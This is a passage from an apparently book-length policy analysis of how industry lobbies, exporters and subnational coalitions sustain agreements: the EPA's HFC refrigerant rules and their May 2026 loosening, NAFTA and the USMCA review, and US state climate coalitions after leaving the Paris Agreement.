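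Biden's EPA used this optional power in October 2023 for more than 40 types of product. Its rule limited the global warming potential of the refrigerant in new equipment, mostly starting between 2025 and 2028. Owners could keep and repair existing equipment. New supermarket and cold-storage systems would have had to use refrigerants with a potential below 150 if they held at least 200 pounds, and generally below 300 if they held less. If a hypothetical supermarket system held 1,000 kilograms of refrigerant and leaked a fifth of it every year, the annual leak would warm the climate as much as 280 tonnes of carbon dioxide at a potential of 1,400, compared with 30 tonnes at 150.

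Three grocery and frozen-food associations sued over the 2023 rule. At the September 2024 hearing, the judges seemed unlikely to side with them, according to *Judges grill challengers of EPA rule to cut climate pollution* (Clark, 2024). The court never had to decide, because by March 2025 the case was on hold and the new administration had promised to reconsider the rule.

The EPA also received four formal petitions to reconsider the rule, listed in its *Petitions for Reconsideration and Judicial Review*. Trane, an equipment maker, wanted an exemption for very cold shipping containers, and a semiconductor association wanted more time for the cooling equipment in chip factories. The other two petitions, one from Chemours and one filed jointly by AHRI, the Alliance and HARDI, the association of refrigeration and air-conditioning distributors, asked for a stricter rule. When the outdoor unit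 of a home air conditioner fails, the rule lets the owner install another one that uses the old HFC. These petitioners wanted to end this option, at least for smaller systems, which would have pushed many owners into buying a complete new system. The EPA eventually refused because of the cost to homeowners. The industry evidently supported the phase-down in large part because it wanted to sell equipment.

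### The revision of May 2026

The second Trump administration's EPA proposed looser limits in October 2025, and the president announced the final version on 21 May 2026 alongside supermarket executives. According to the EPA (2026), food retailers had asked for a delay until the end of 2032, with an interim limit of 1,400. They argued that carbon dioxide systems cost too much and used too much energy, that many local building codes did not yet allow flammable refrigerants, and that too few technicians knew how to handle them.

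A newly formed trade association asked for a global warming potential limit of 700 for refrigerants in cold stores, citing deaths and injuries from ammonia leaks. Another association replied with a survey in which more than 90% of American cold-storage systems already ran on ammonia or carbon dioxide. The EPA sided with the new association for the interim period.

| New equipment | 2023 rule | 2026 rule |
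|---|---|---|
| Supermarket systems | Limit of 150 or 300 from January 2027 | Limit of 1,400 from January 2027, then 150 or 300 from January 2032 |
| Smaller remote systems for shops | Limit of 150 or 300 from January 2026 | Limit of 1,400, then 150 or 300 from January 2032 |
| Cold stores | Limit of 150 or 300 from January 2026 | Limit of 700, then 150 or 300 from January 2032 |
| Small cooling units for chip factories | Limits from January 2026 or 2028 | Same limits from January 2030 |
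| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | Limits from January 2026 | Same limits from January 2028 |
| Home air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | Install by the end of 2025 | No deadline |

Supermarkets therefore gained five more years to meet the strict limits, and cold stores gained six. The interim limits still exclude some older blends, such as R-404A, which has a global warming potential of nearly 4,000. The strict limits had already applied to cold stores and smaller shop systems for almost seven months when the new rule took effect on 27 July.

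### What the $976 million leaves out

The EPA says the revision will save $976 million between 2026 and 2050 if later savings are discounted at 3% a year, or $653 million at 7%. Either total is equivalent to $56 million a year, or about 43 cents a year for each of some 130 million American households if the equipment's owners passed on all of it. A saving this small is hard to reconcile with the claim in EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), a fact sheet, that under the old rule grocery stores "would not have been able to afford equipment to store perishable foods".

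The estimate covers only what buyers would save on installing and running equipment. The EPA lists several costs but does not estimate them in dollars: the money manufacturers and suppliers had invested, the extra warming, and the effect on the HFC market. The estimate also leaves out possible gains, chiefly from avoiding disruption to chip production, so not all the omissions make the rule look better. The agency says the analysis is for information only and played no part in its decision.

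Higher HFC prices could cancel some of the saving. Suppose the baseline is 100 units, so that the AIM Act allows 30 in 2029, and repairs to existing equipment need 27 of them. If new supermarkets need only two units, the 30 are enough. But if looser limits raise the supermarkets' demand to six, total demand is 33 units and the price rises for all buyers, including a family repairing a leaking air conditioner. The EPA concedes that the revision may tighten supply and raise prices for other users.

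The same cap limits the climate damage, at least while demand exceeds supply, because HFCs used in supermarkets aren't available for other uses. But a refrigeration system that a supermarket buys in 2031 may need HFCs for many years. Its owner will then have a reason to resist further cuts, having already paid for equipment that depends on them.

### A split among the manufacturers

John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, told Chemnick that the delay punishes companies that invested in new products, to the benefit of those that did not. The companies that invested have already spent the money, and they get no return on it while nobody has to buy the products. He and others argued that Chinese manufacturers could now go on selling older models to American grocers at lower prices. HARDI's Alex Ayers added that slower adoption at home would make it harder for American companies to export the new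 technology.

Hillphoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration equipment for grocers, had tripled the workforce at a factory in Georgia and hired staff in Virginia and Iowa to be ready for the original deadlines. One of its directors told an EPA hearing that a delay would undermine years of investment. Lennox, which makes heating and cooling equipment, warned the agency that it had millions of dollars tied up in raw materials and that customers would cancel orders. Its head of government affairs later said that orders had dipped in the last quarter of 2025, after the EPA had signalled the change. These are the companies' own accounts, given while they were lobbying. Even so, the Hillphoenix case comes close to showing a rule creating its own defender, since the company hired people to meet the deadlines and then fought the delay.

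The refrigerant producers were less united. Solstice Advanced Materials, the former Honeywell business that sells HFC alternatives, asked the EPA to keep as much of the 2023 rule as possible but suggested shorter extensions as a compromise. Chemours responded more mildly. A spokesperson said that the transition was already well advanced, especially in homes and small businesses, and that the rule would not change underlying demand. Chemours may have had less to lose than a factory that builds only carbon dioxide systems, because it sells R-449A and R-513A, blends that the EPA named among the refrigerants the interim limits would allow.

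Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia company that builds industrial systems, thought the EPA had not gone far enough. Vice President Vance visited its staff in August 2025. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reported that the company was suing the agency by November 2026.

Unlike the few firms in the first chapter's invented example, which faced millions of scattered households, the manufacturers faced supermarkets, which are also large, organised and easy to gather at the White House. The supermarkets could also present their own savings as cheaper food, a better slogan than a return on investment in refrigeration equipment.

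### The cases in court

The Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* (2026) lists five lawsuits against the revision, all in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. HARDI and two contractors' associations filed first, on 24 June, and AHRI and the Alliance sued the next day. The Natural Resources Defense Council, eighteen states with Washington and New York City, and Alta with a trade association sued in July. HARDI called the new dates "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). The industry groups challenged the provisions on supermarkets and smaller shop systems, and HARDI's coalition also challenged those on cold stores. They did not challenge the relief for chip factories and for unsold home air conditioners, which some of their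 members had wanted. Four trade associations, including one of the grocery groups that had sued over the 2023 rule, asked to join the case on the EPA's side.

One argument against the rule is that it took effect too soon. Under the AIM Act, an equipment rule may not take effect until a year after the EPA issues it, but this one took effect after about 60 days. The argument will no longer matter if the judges decide after that year has passed. On 18 August AHRI and the Alliance therefore asked the court to hurry, citing costs that manufacturers could not recover later. Under their proposed schedule, the court would have heard arguments by December and ruled in 2027 at the earliest (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). Even if the groups won then, supermarkets would already have spent months ordering equipment under the looser limits.

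Legal challenges to the AIM Act itself have been less successful. In August 2025 the same appeals court upheld the Biden administration's system for distributing allowances, after refusing the EPA's request to pause the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden-era Hydrofluorocarbons Rule Survives Legal Challenges* (2025). Choice Refrigerants, a small Georgia company that blamed the system for cutting its market share by nearly a third, then asked the Supreme Court to rule that Congress had given the EPA too much power. ACHR News reported that 21 states backed the request.

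HARDI and the plumbing contractors took the EPA's side in a May 2026 brief (HARDI and PHCC, 2026). HARDI had sued over the first allowance rule in 2021, arguing unsuccessfully that the agency could not regulate HFCs in blends. The two cases raised different questions, but HARDI's members had clearly found reasons to want the programme to continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the later challenge in June 2026 (Kurt, 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

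### The law held and the equipment deadlines moved

The AIM Act's cut in HFCs to 15% of baseline by 2036 is unchanged, although the EPA now calls the Act "inherently inflationary". In its own rules, the EPA kept the allowance system but not the equipment deadlines. It issued allowances for 2026, which Williams (2026), a company still waiting to join the programme, challenged in court.

There is less evidence on enforcement and budget. In March 2025 the EPA promised not to pursue makers of very cold shipping containers for breaking the 2023 limits, but the concession was narrow, and Biden's EPA had already agreed to reconsider the point. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to exempt refrigeration units on trucks and shipping containers from the duty to repair leaks. Among private companies, most cold stores and some supermarkets had moved away from HFCs before the deadlines, but Lennox's orders suggest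 that other buyers will wait to switch.

The United States also remains a party to the Montreal Protocol and its Kigali Amendment. Harvard's tracker recorded no withdrawal up to 26 May 2026, and a withdrawal takes effect only a year after notice, so any notice given since then could not have ended membership by December.

It is uncertain how much of this the manufacturers' lobbying explains. It probably helped to produce the AIM Act and the wide margin in the Senate, and any attempt to repeal the Act would have to get past legislators with refrigeration factories in their states. The case that lobbying kept the United States in the Kigali Amendment is weaker, because there is no public sign that the administration tried to leave and backed down. Leaving would have gained it little, since the AIM Act would still have required the cuts and American exporters would have faced the trade ban from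 2033. The same administration chose to leave the UN climate convention, which lacks comparable support from American manufacturers. But that treaty is also far better known, and attacking it appeals to many of the president's voters, who have probably never heard of the Kigali Amendment.

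## Exporters and North American trade agreements

American refrigerant makers backed the Kigali Amendment partly to protect their exports. Exports are the main benefit of a trade agreement. Each government lowers its tariffs on condition that its partners lower theirs, and firms that sell abroad would lose customers if the agreement collapsed. American exporters have had a reason to defend such agreements since the 1930s. They helped save one in 2017 but were much less successful in 2026.

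### How reciprocity gives exporters a stake

Before 1934 Congress set American tariffs itself, and most groups that asked for protection got it. Gilligan argues in *Empowering Exporters* that this happened because consumers would have found it hard to organise against a tariff. Exporters had little reason to oppose one either. A wheat grower might pay more for a plough because of a steel tariff, but repealing the tariff would not have opened any foreign market to wheat.

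The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 raised duties on a wide range of imports, and other countries raised theirs. In *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, Nzelibe (2018) recounts that American exporters, facing high barriers in Europe, then managed to organise. In 1934 Congress passed the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, which let the president cut American duties by up to half in agreements with countries that cut their own. In *The New Deal and Reciprocal Trade Agreements, 1932-1943*, Irwin (2017) calls this grant of power unprecedented.

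Making tariff cuts conditional on cuts by other countries gave exporters a stronger reason to lobby for lower tariffs at home. In a hypothetical example, steelmakers earn $80 million a year from a steel tariff, and wheat growers would earn an extra $120 million a year if a foreign country cut its wheat tariff. When Congress votes on the steel tariff alone, the steelmakers have $80 million a year at stake and the growers have almost nothing. If the foreign country will cut its wheat tariff only in return for a lower steel tariff, the growers have $120 million a year at stake, and more once they have bought land and silos to serve the new market.

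Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, consider the reciprocity requirement the key innovation of the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934. They argue that exports grew under the Act and increased political support for further tariff cuts, and they find that export interests were correlated with votes in Congress for freer trade. Republicans voted overwhelmingly against the Act in 1934 and against renewing it in 1937 and 1940. They had promised to repeal it, but began to support it in the 1940s. Irwin and Kroszner, in *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945*, find that the party had become more sensitive to export interests, possibly because of the Act itself, and see little sign that its beliefs had changed.

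That sequence of dates is close to what is needed to show that an agreement created its own support, but the war is another possible explanation. By 1945 it had wrecked most of America's industrial competitors, so American manufacturers had plenty to export and few imports to fear, regardless of what Congress had done in 1934. Nzelibe also cites work by Judith Goldstein and Robert Gulotty showing that the tariff cuts fell mostly on industries with little influence in Congress, while the best-connected ones kept their protection, so exporters did not simply defeat the protectionists.

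### Treaties won in a fight

Nzelibe argues more broadly that a treaty lasts longer if its supporters had to fight for it at home. The prospect of a long fight deters groups with only a mild interest in the treaty. The remaining groups learn to work together against an opponent, which helps them if someone attacks the treaty later. The fight also shows politicians which groups value the treaty, because spending years and money on it is harder to fake than a statement of support. A treaty that passes by consensus has none of these advantages, and Nzelibe argues that no one defends it.

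Protectionist firms, which lose from trade agreements, can also help sustain them. These firms gain when their government punishes a partner's breach by raising tariffs. The threat of punishment is therefore believable, because each government knows that the other has a lobby eager to retaliate. Nzelibe calls this "mutually assured defection" and expects it to deter politicians from abandoning trade agreements for short-term gain. He adds that the protectionist opposition should be strong but not too strong.

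Nzelibe's American example is NAFTA, the 1993 agreement with Canada and Mexico, which passed the House of Representatives by only 234 votes to 200 and the Senate by 61 to 38. The unions' campaign against it was their biggest lobbying effort since the 1930s. They lost but stayed organised, and later in the decade they helped to deny President Clinton "fast track", the authority to submit trade deals to Congress for a vote without amendments. The fight over NAFTA therefore strengthened the agreement's opponents as well as its supporters, an effect that Nzelibe plays down.

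### Investment treaties and the criminal court

Nzelibe contrasts trade agreements with investment treaties, in which governments promise not to seize foreign investors' property without compensation and let investors take claims to arbitration. The United States has signed more than 40 of these treaties, and the Senate approved the early ones unanimously. Unions that had fought trade deals stayed away from the hearings, and the big multinationals did not lobby much either.

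According to Nzelibe, such consensus treaties have three weaknesses:

- Their reciprocity is an illusion. If Bolivia seized American property, the United States would not seize Bolivian property in return, because its own constitution forbids it. Bolivia can therefore break the treaty without fear of the same treatment.
- Their benefits are diffuse, because they go to all present and future investors.
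- Nobody knows who will pay. A lawsuit years later might hit sugar growers or an environmental group, and neither has a reason to oppose the treaty when it comes up for approval. Once a lawsuit threatens a particular group, that group has a strong reason to attack the treaty.

Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela left the World Bank's arbitration convention between 2007 and 2012, after investors brought claims against them. Argentina stayed in, but one government tried to avoid paying investors who had won their claims, and a later government paid them. Events since Nzelibe wrote mostly fit his account. The European Union left the Energy Charter Treaty, under which investors can sue governments over energy policy, in 2025, but Ecuador rejoined the World Bank convention in 2021.

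He treats the International Criminal Court as another consensus treaty, one that governments joined with little domestic opposition and some African governments later turned against. Burundi left in 2017 and the Philippines in 2019, and Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in 2025 that they would leave. But South Africa and the Gambia reversed their 2016 decisions to withdraw, and most members have stayed, so the treaty has been less fragile than he suggests.

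The comparison is also flawed because trade agreements differ from investment treaties in two ways. They are adopted after a fight, and partners can retaliate if someone breaks them. Retaliation alone might explain why they last. The Montreal Protocol also fits Nzelibe's argument poorly, since the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to none. The chemical industry had fought over regulation for more than a decade, which Nzelibe could count as conflict, but the producers' strongest reasons to defend the treaty came from plants they built after the vote.

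### The appeals body that exporters did not save

Nzelibe's main example of a durable treaty is the World Trade Organization (WTO). He expects the groups that gain from such agreements to defend both the tariff cuts and the courts that enforce the agreements. When his article appeared in March 2018, the United States was already blocking new judges for the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to take a case, and the last judge's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments. A government that loses a dispute can now appeal to a body with no members, which leaves the dispute unresolved.

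American exporters did not prevent the weakening of the Appellate Body. A lower tariff on pork earns a meat company money on every shipment, while an appeals judge might help it once in ten years, if at all. Steelmakers and other industries protected from cheap imports by anti-dumping duties cared more, because the Appellate Body had repeatedly ruled against the methods that the United States used to calculate those duties. The concentrated interest was therefore in weakening the institution. Exporters may reliably defend their access to particular markets without defending the courts that protect it.

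### The withdrawal order of April 2017

NAFTA provides the best evidence for Nzelibe's argument. In his 2016 campaign, Donald Trump promised to renegotiate the agreement or leave it. In late April 2017 his staff drafted an order to begin withdrawal, which required only six months' notice. After the press reported the draft on 26 April, the Mexican peso and the Canadian dollar fell, and farm groups, business associations and Republican senators objected. The National Corn Growers Association reminded the president that corn farmers had helped elect him and said that withdrawal would be disastrous for American agriculture.

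Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue brought the president a map of the places that would suffer most, many of which had voted for Trump. The leaders of Canada and Mexico also called. That night the White House announced that Trump would not end the agreement for the time being. He later told the Washington Post that he had been ready to end it, and said the map showed how many of his supporters were farmers.

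Many farm groups already had an interest in NAFTA when they lobbied for it in 1993, but the agreement made that interest much larger. American farm exports to Mexico rose from about $4 billion in 1993 to about $18 billion in 2016, though population growth and inflation partly explain the increase. Carmakers had spread their plants across all three countries and could not move them cheaply. It is uncertain how far the lobbying decided the matter, because the phone calls, the currency markets and some of Trump's own advisers gave him reasons to stay in the agreement on the same day. The draft order may also have been a bargaining tactic. The map is still good evidence that the farmers had some influence, because it would have meant little to a president who did not need their votes.

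### A replacement with an end date

The three governments instead negotiated a new agreement, the USMCA, which took effect on 1 July 2020. Democrats in the House held out for stronger enforcement of workers' rights in Mexico, and the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, then endorsed the agreement. It passed the House by 385 votes to 41 and the Senate by 89 to 10. The USMCA also ended most investors' right to sue the three governments, as Nzelibe would have predicted.

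The USMCA inherited the exporters and manufacturers that had defended NAFTA, so such large majorities do not necessarily make it one of Nzelibe's weak consensus treaties. He also allows for winners who buy off their opponents. The agreement's clearest weakness is its provision for expiry. Wilson Center's *What 'Not Renewed' Means* explains that the USMCA ends after 16 years unless all three countries confirm that they want to extend it, and that they must hold a joint review after six. Its defenders therefore had to persuade the president to confirm an extension in 2026, whereas in 2017 they only had to stop him from withdrawing from NAFTA, which had no such provision.

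### Which tariffs spared USMCA goods

In March 2025, before the review, Trump imposed 25% tariffs on most goods from Canada and Mexico under an emergency powers law. The next day, after he spoke with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, the White House announced a one-month exemption for cars. A day later he exempted all goods that met the USMCA's rules of origin, which specify how much of a product must come from North America.

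Only about half of American imports from Mexico claimed USMCA treatment at the time, because ordinary duties were often too low to justify the paperwork. With the exemption, filing the paperwork saved importers 25% of the goods' value. *T-MEC* (Quintana, 2026) reports that by October 2026 about 88% of imports from Mexico complied and were exempt. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the tariffs seem to have given many more importers a direct interest in keeping the agreement.

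The exemption also outlasted the emergency tariffs, which the Supreme Court struck down in February 2026. In July the administration replaced them with a 10% global tariff that again exempted goods that complied with the USMCA, as Narcity's *How Trump's tariffs are hitting Canadian goods* reports. Other tariffs were less favorable to such goods.

| American tariff | Goods that comply with the USMCA |
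|---|---|
| 25% emergency tariffs on Canada and Mexico, from March 2025 | Exempt after three days |
| 10% global tariff, from July 2026 | Exempt |
| 25% on cars and larger trucks | Pay only on non-American content |
| 50% on steel and aluminium | No general exemption |
| 50% on selected Canadian goods, from August 2026 | No exemption |

The last of these damaged the agreement most. On 22 August 2026, after talks with Canada collapsed, the United States began collecting 50% duties on about $20 billion of Canadian goods a year, whether or not they complied with the USMCA. It relied on Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the Smoot-Hawley Act. The 1934 amendment to that Act, which created the reciprocal system, had left presidents this power.

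Mondaq's *From Duties To Import Bans* gives the official reasons for the duties: Canadian provinces had banned American alcohol, and Canada had administered its cheese quotas unfairly and taxed American vehicles that did not meet the agreement's rules. The first two are complaints on behalf of American exporters. Dairy companies had long wanted better access to the Canadian cheese market, but they may not have asked for these tariffs. Reciprocity gives exporters a reason to complain when a partner keeps its market closed, and a government hostile to the agreement can use their complaints against it.

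Retaliation did not restore the bargain either, at least in the first months. Canada, which had withdrawn most of its earlier counter-tariffs in September 2025, now retaliated with duties of up to 50% on C$27.6 billion of American goods from 8 September. Within hours Trump signed import bans on certain Canadian alcohol, dairy products and motorcycles. He had already said that all Canadian cars, trucks and parts would face a 50% tariff from January 2027. Nzelibe's theory assumes that a government fears its partner's retaliation, but Canada depends far more on selling to the United States than the United States does on selling to Canada.

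Congress gave the president control over tariffs in 1934 so that he could negotiate them down. Later trade laws let presidents raise tariffs for reasons such as national security. The president did not need a vote in Congress to impose the duties of 2025 and 2026, so exporters' allies there could help them less than when Congress was voting on trade agreements.

### The refusal of 1 July 2026

The USMCA's first joint review took place online on 1 July 2026. Canada and Mexico wanted to extend the agreement, but the United States refused to renew it "in its current form", in the words of the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The administration wanted changes that would bring back manufacturing jobs and reduce the trade deficits with both neighbours, according to Insurance Journal's *US Declines to Extend North American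 Trade Deal* (2026).

The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had already told Congress he would not "rubberstamp" an extension. He granted that the agreement had given North American trade some certainty, but said it had not done enough for American manufacturing. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Won't Rubberstamp USMCA Extension, Greer Says* also lists narrower complaints, including underfunded customs systems in Mexico and Canadian restrictions on digital services.

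A refusal to extend the agreement threatens exporters much less than a withdrawal would. For a firm that earns $1 million a year from the agreement and discounts future money at 5% a year, the ten years that remain until 2036 are worth about $7.7 million today. An extension to 2042 would have added about $3.1 million, and the three governments can still agree on one later. In April 2017, a comparable firm could have lost nearly all of this value within six months. The smaller threat is a plausible reason the lobbies responded more calmly this time.

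### A divided lobby

Wyant (2026), in *USMCA up for review, but will Trump nix the agreement?*, reported in June that farm groups supported renewal. Dairy exporters had particularly good reason to, since Canada and Mexico buy more than 40% of American dairy exports by value. But Little Apple Post's *U.S. agriculture groups react as USMCA enters first joint review* (2026) reports mild responses from exporters to the refusal to renew. A vice president of the US Dairy Export Council said that "getting USMCA right" mattered enormously to the industry. The National Pork Producers Council would have liked an immediate renewal but thanked Greer for staying at the negotiating table.

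Some farm and manufacturing groups backed the refusal, mainly those whose members compete with Mexican or Canadian goods at home. Such producers had already won some protection inside the agreement. In July 2025 the Commerce Department put an anti-dumping duty of about 17% on most fresh tomatoes from Mexico, as Florida growers had urged.

Many other groups wanted to keep the agreement but change how it works. Expansión's *Más controles y más ventas, las exigencias del agro de EU* summarises what several of them told the House Agriculture Committee:

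- Western Growers, whose members grow fruit, vegetables and nuts, wants American inspectors to visit Mexican farms at short notice and to shut out produce from farms that refuse. It also wants stronger rules on Mexican wages, since labour makes up about 40% of the cost of growing fruit and vegetables.
- Dairy Farmers of America worries about Mexico's plan to become self-sufficient in milk. American dairy sales to Mexico came to $2.6 billion in 2025.
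- The American Soybean Association wants joint inspections of grain trains. At present, soil in a shipment can mean a fumigation that costs about $70,000 a train and delays it by two days.
- The Meat Institute wants Mexico to stop requiring paper copies of digital health certificates, which the two governments could arrange without touching the agreement.

The Agricultural Coalition for USMCA warned that new limits on Mexican produce could provoke retaliation against American farm exports. Western Growers would have members on both sides of such a dispute, because some of them export to Mexico or have invested in farms abroad.

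Exporters may not defend an agreement when they want better terms, because some pressure on the other side can help them get those terms. The refusal created that pressure, and each group could hope to get its own request into the new text. But the administration may take their willingness to bargain as permission to hold out for demands that none of them share.

### A second round of consultation

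The US law implementing the USMCA guarantees these groups a chance to be heard. Before a joint review, USTR must request public comments and hold a hearing. It must also report its plans to Congress at least 180 days before the review, as Covington's *The United States, Mexico, and Canada Launch Domestic Consultation Processes* (2025) explains. USTR opened the first consultation in September 2025 (USTR, 2025) and held the hearing from 3 to 5 December.

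USTR opened the second consultation in early October 2026, ahead of the 2027 review. Neuffer (2026), in *USTR initiates next stage of USMCA review*, reports that comments are due by 12 January 2027 and that USTR had not yet set a hearing date. The topics largely repeat those of 2025, including compliance and the investment climate. Quintana noticed that the new notice leaves out the North American Competitiveness Committee, the only body for three-way cooperation that the earlier notice had singled out for comment. Washington may have dropped it because it prefers to deal with its neighbours separately. By then it had held four formal bilateral meetings with Mexico, according to El Cronista's *¿Se alarga la revisión?*.

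The new timetable rules out an extension in 2026. McLoone (2026) reports in *Canada, Mexico Back USMCA Renewal In China Meeting* that the leaders of Canada and Mexico repeated their support for renewal when they met in China on 18 November. Canada's negotiators sounded less hopeful, telling members of parliament that a deal was still possible but that Canada had to prepare for a future without tariff-free access, according to Head Topics' compilation of press reports, *LeBlanc updates advisory committee on Canada-U.S. trade talks after midterm elections*. It also links a softer American tone towards Canada to November's midterm elections, in which exit polls suggested that voters disliked the tariffs. If that link is real, unorganised voters may have helped Canada more than the organised exporters did.

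### Still in force, but worth less

In early December 2026 the United States remains a party to the USMCA and has not repealed the law that implements it. Legal 500's *The USMCA After July 1, 2026, Review* (2026) confirms that the agreement runs until 2036 unless the three countries renew it or one of them leaves on six months' notice. The tariff rules under the agreement have held up less well. Most Mexican goods still enter free of the new duties, but steel, aluminium and $20 billion of Canadian goods do not. For cars, the Commerce Department has extended authorisations for reduced tariffs from 1 December 2026 to 1 March 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA prorrogam até 1º de março autorizações para tarifas reduzidas a carros*. Trump's threatened 50% tariff on Canadian vehicles would take effect two months before those authorisations expire.

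The clearest loss in enforcement is the WTO's appeals body. There is little evidence about budgets, though Western Growers complains that supervision of Mexico's labour reforms lacks money.

Private firms have kept trading under the agreement, and more of them now do the paperwork to qualify for it. New investment is harder to judge. Legal 500 warns that annual reviews may make companies hesitate to invest, in which case the agreement would also gain new defenders more slowly. On 1 December, ABC Color reported that railway associations from all three countries had jointly asked for a long extension. The Mexican association's president said a long extension would let companies keep investing in capacity and border crossings. Trains carried about $95 billion of goods between the United States and Mexico in 2025, and about $90 billion between the United States and Canada.

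## States, cities and firms after the US left the Paris Agreement

American companies had much less to lose if the US left the 2015 Paris climate agreement than if it left NAFTA. Under Paris, each member sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gases, updates it every five years, and faces no penalty for missing it. A pork exporter could estimate what the end of NAFTA would cost, but a wind farm builder could not easily do the same for Paris, because its orders depended on federal tax credits and state laws that would stay in force if the country left.

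Many companies objected when President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Apple, Google and ExxonMobil had urged him to stay, and Elon Musk and Disney's Robert Iger resigned from his advisory councils over the decision. Governors, mayors and firms then formed subnational coalitions, groups that pledge to keep to an agreement their national government has left. The United States has since left the agreement, rejoined it and left again.

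### The coalitions of June 2017

The Democratic governors of Washington, New York and California launched the U.S. Climate Alliance on the day of Trump's speech. The Republican governors of Massachusetts and Vermont joined within days, and Maryland's followed in 2018. By September 2025 the alliance had two dozen governors, who represented about 55% of the American population and 60% of the economy (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2025).

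We Are Still In began the following week as an open letter with about 1,200 signatories, mostly companies, cities and universities. By November 2020 it had nearly 4,000, including tribal nations and religious groups, according to We Are Still In's *As the United States officially withdraws from the Paris Climate Agreement* (2020). In 2021 it merged with America's Pledge, a project that added up what such groups were doing about emissions, and became America Is All In.

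Charities paid for much of this work. The United Nations Foundation, a private charity, hosted the Alliance's staff, and Michael Bloomberg's foundation funded America's Pledge and later America Is All In, so the coalitions could carry on without federal money. But their staff had no financial stake in American membership, unlike the ozone officers whose jobs depend on the Montreal Protocol. If anything, donors had more reason to fund the coalitions after the country left.

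### Pledges and state laws

Governors in the U.S. Climate Alliance promise to cut their states' combined net emissions from 2005 levels by at least 26–28% by 2025, 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035. The Alliance's *Alliance Governors Spotlight Clean Energy Affordability Solutions* (2026) adds a goal of net zero by 2050. The 2025 target was President Obama's national target under Paris, and the 2030 and 2035 targets match President Biden's. The states could thus adopt targets set under the treaty, but no court can make a governor meet them.

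A governor can also leave the Alliance at will, as Nevada's new Republican governor did in 2023. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) records that new governors in Hawaii, Massachusetts, Oregon, Maryland and Pennsylvania kept their states in the Alliance that year; all five were Democrats.

State laws are harder to undo. California's legislature voted in 2016, before Trump's election, to cut emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2030. The state's carbon market makes companies buy permits for much of what they emit, and in 2025 the legislature extended it to 2045. Washington State created a similar market in 2021. Opponents asked voters to repeal it in 2024 and lost by about 62% to 38%, which Environmental Defense Fund's *U.S. States Can Make Significant Impact on U.S. Emissions Despite Federal Headwinds* calls a 2:1 margin.

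Even friendly governments sometimes fail to carry out their own laws. New York passed one of the country's strictest climate laws in 2019, but its regulators missed the January 2024 deadline for rules to enforce it. Environmental groups sued, and in October 2025 a state judge ordered the regulators to issue the rules. To end a long budget fight, Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a member of the Alliance, agreed in November 2025 to abandon the state's plan to join the north-eastern carbon market.

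Most of the companies' promises were declarations too. The six largest American banks had joined an international alliance whose members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions. All six left in the weeks before Trump's second inauguration, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

### Did members cut more than they would have anyway?

The Alliance reports that its members cut net emissions by 24% between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16% for other states and territories and 19% for the whole country. Rhodium Group, a research firm, produced these figures from federal data. They are probably about right, but they reveal little about the effect of joining, because the Alliance did not exist for the first twelve of those eighteen years. California passed its first climate law in 2006, and the north-eastern carbon market opened in 2009. The states that joined in 2017 were already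 cutting emissions, and most had Democratic governors who would have wanted to keep cutting them anyway.

Markets and federal policy also contributed to the growth in generating capacity and the fall in emissions. The U.S. Climate Alliance's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) reports that members have added nearly 200 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2005. But Texas, which never joined the Alliance, produces more wind power than any other state. The Alliance itself attributes part of its 3.5% fall in emissions between 2022 and 2023 to federal policies.

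A better study would compare how much emissions cuts sped up after 2017 in member and non-member states. Suppose members' emissions fell by 1% a year before 2017 and 2% a year afterwards, while those of similar non-members fell by 0.5% and then 1% (these figures are invented). The decline sped up by one percentage point for members and half a point for non-members, so the estimated effect of membership would be half a point a year. Even this difference might not be due to the Alliance, because voters who elect a governor keen on climate laws are likely to get those laws whether or not the governor joins. No sound published estimate seems to separate the effect of membership from that of the politics that led to it.

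Some of the cuts might also shift emissions to other states. Resources for the Future's *State Climate Policy Opportunities* modelled what would happen if three regional groups of Alliance states required 80% of their electricity to come from non-emitting sources by 2030. In the model, members' annual emissions fell by 26 million tonnes, but other states' emissions rose by 6 million because some clean-energy investment moved to the member states. The net reduction of 20 million tonnes is about 0.4% of American emissions. The model assumed federal tax credits that Congress has since cut back.

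States can also look greener than they are when they buy goods made elsewhere. The Alliance estimates that its members produce about 40% of American emissions. IREES's *Can U.S. multi-state climate mitigation agreements work?* puts their share at 52.4% by counting the emissions from making everything they consume. Counted this way, the emissions of Massachusetts and New York could be more than one and a half times what they emit at home, according to the paper.

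The members are also falling behind their own pledges. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.5% a year between 2005 and 2023, but would have to fall by almost 6% a year from 2023 to reach a 50% cut by 2030. The U.S. Climate Alliance later reported a cut of "nearly a quarter" by 2024, which suggests that little changed that year.

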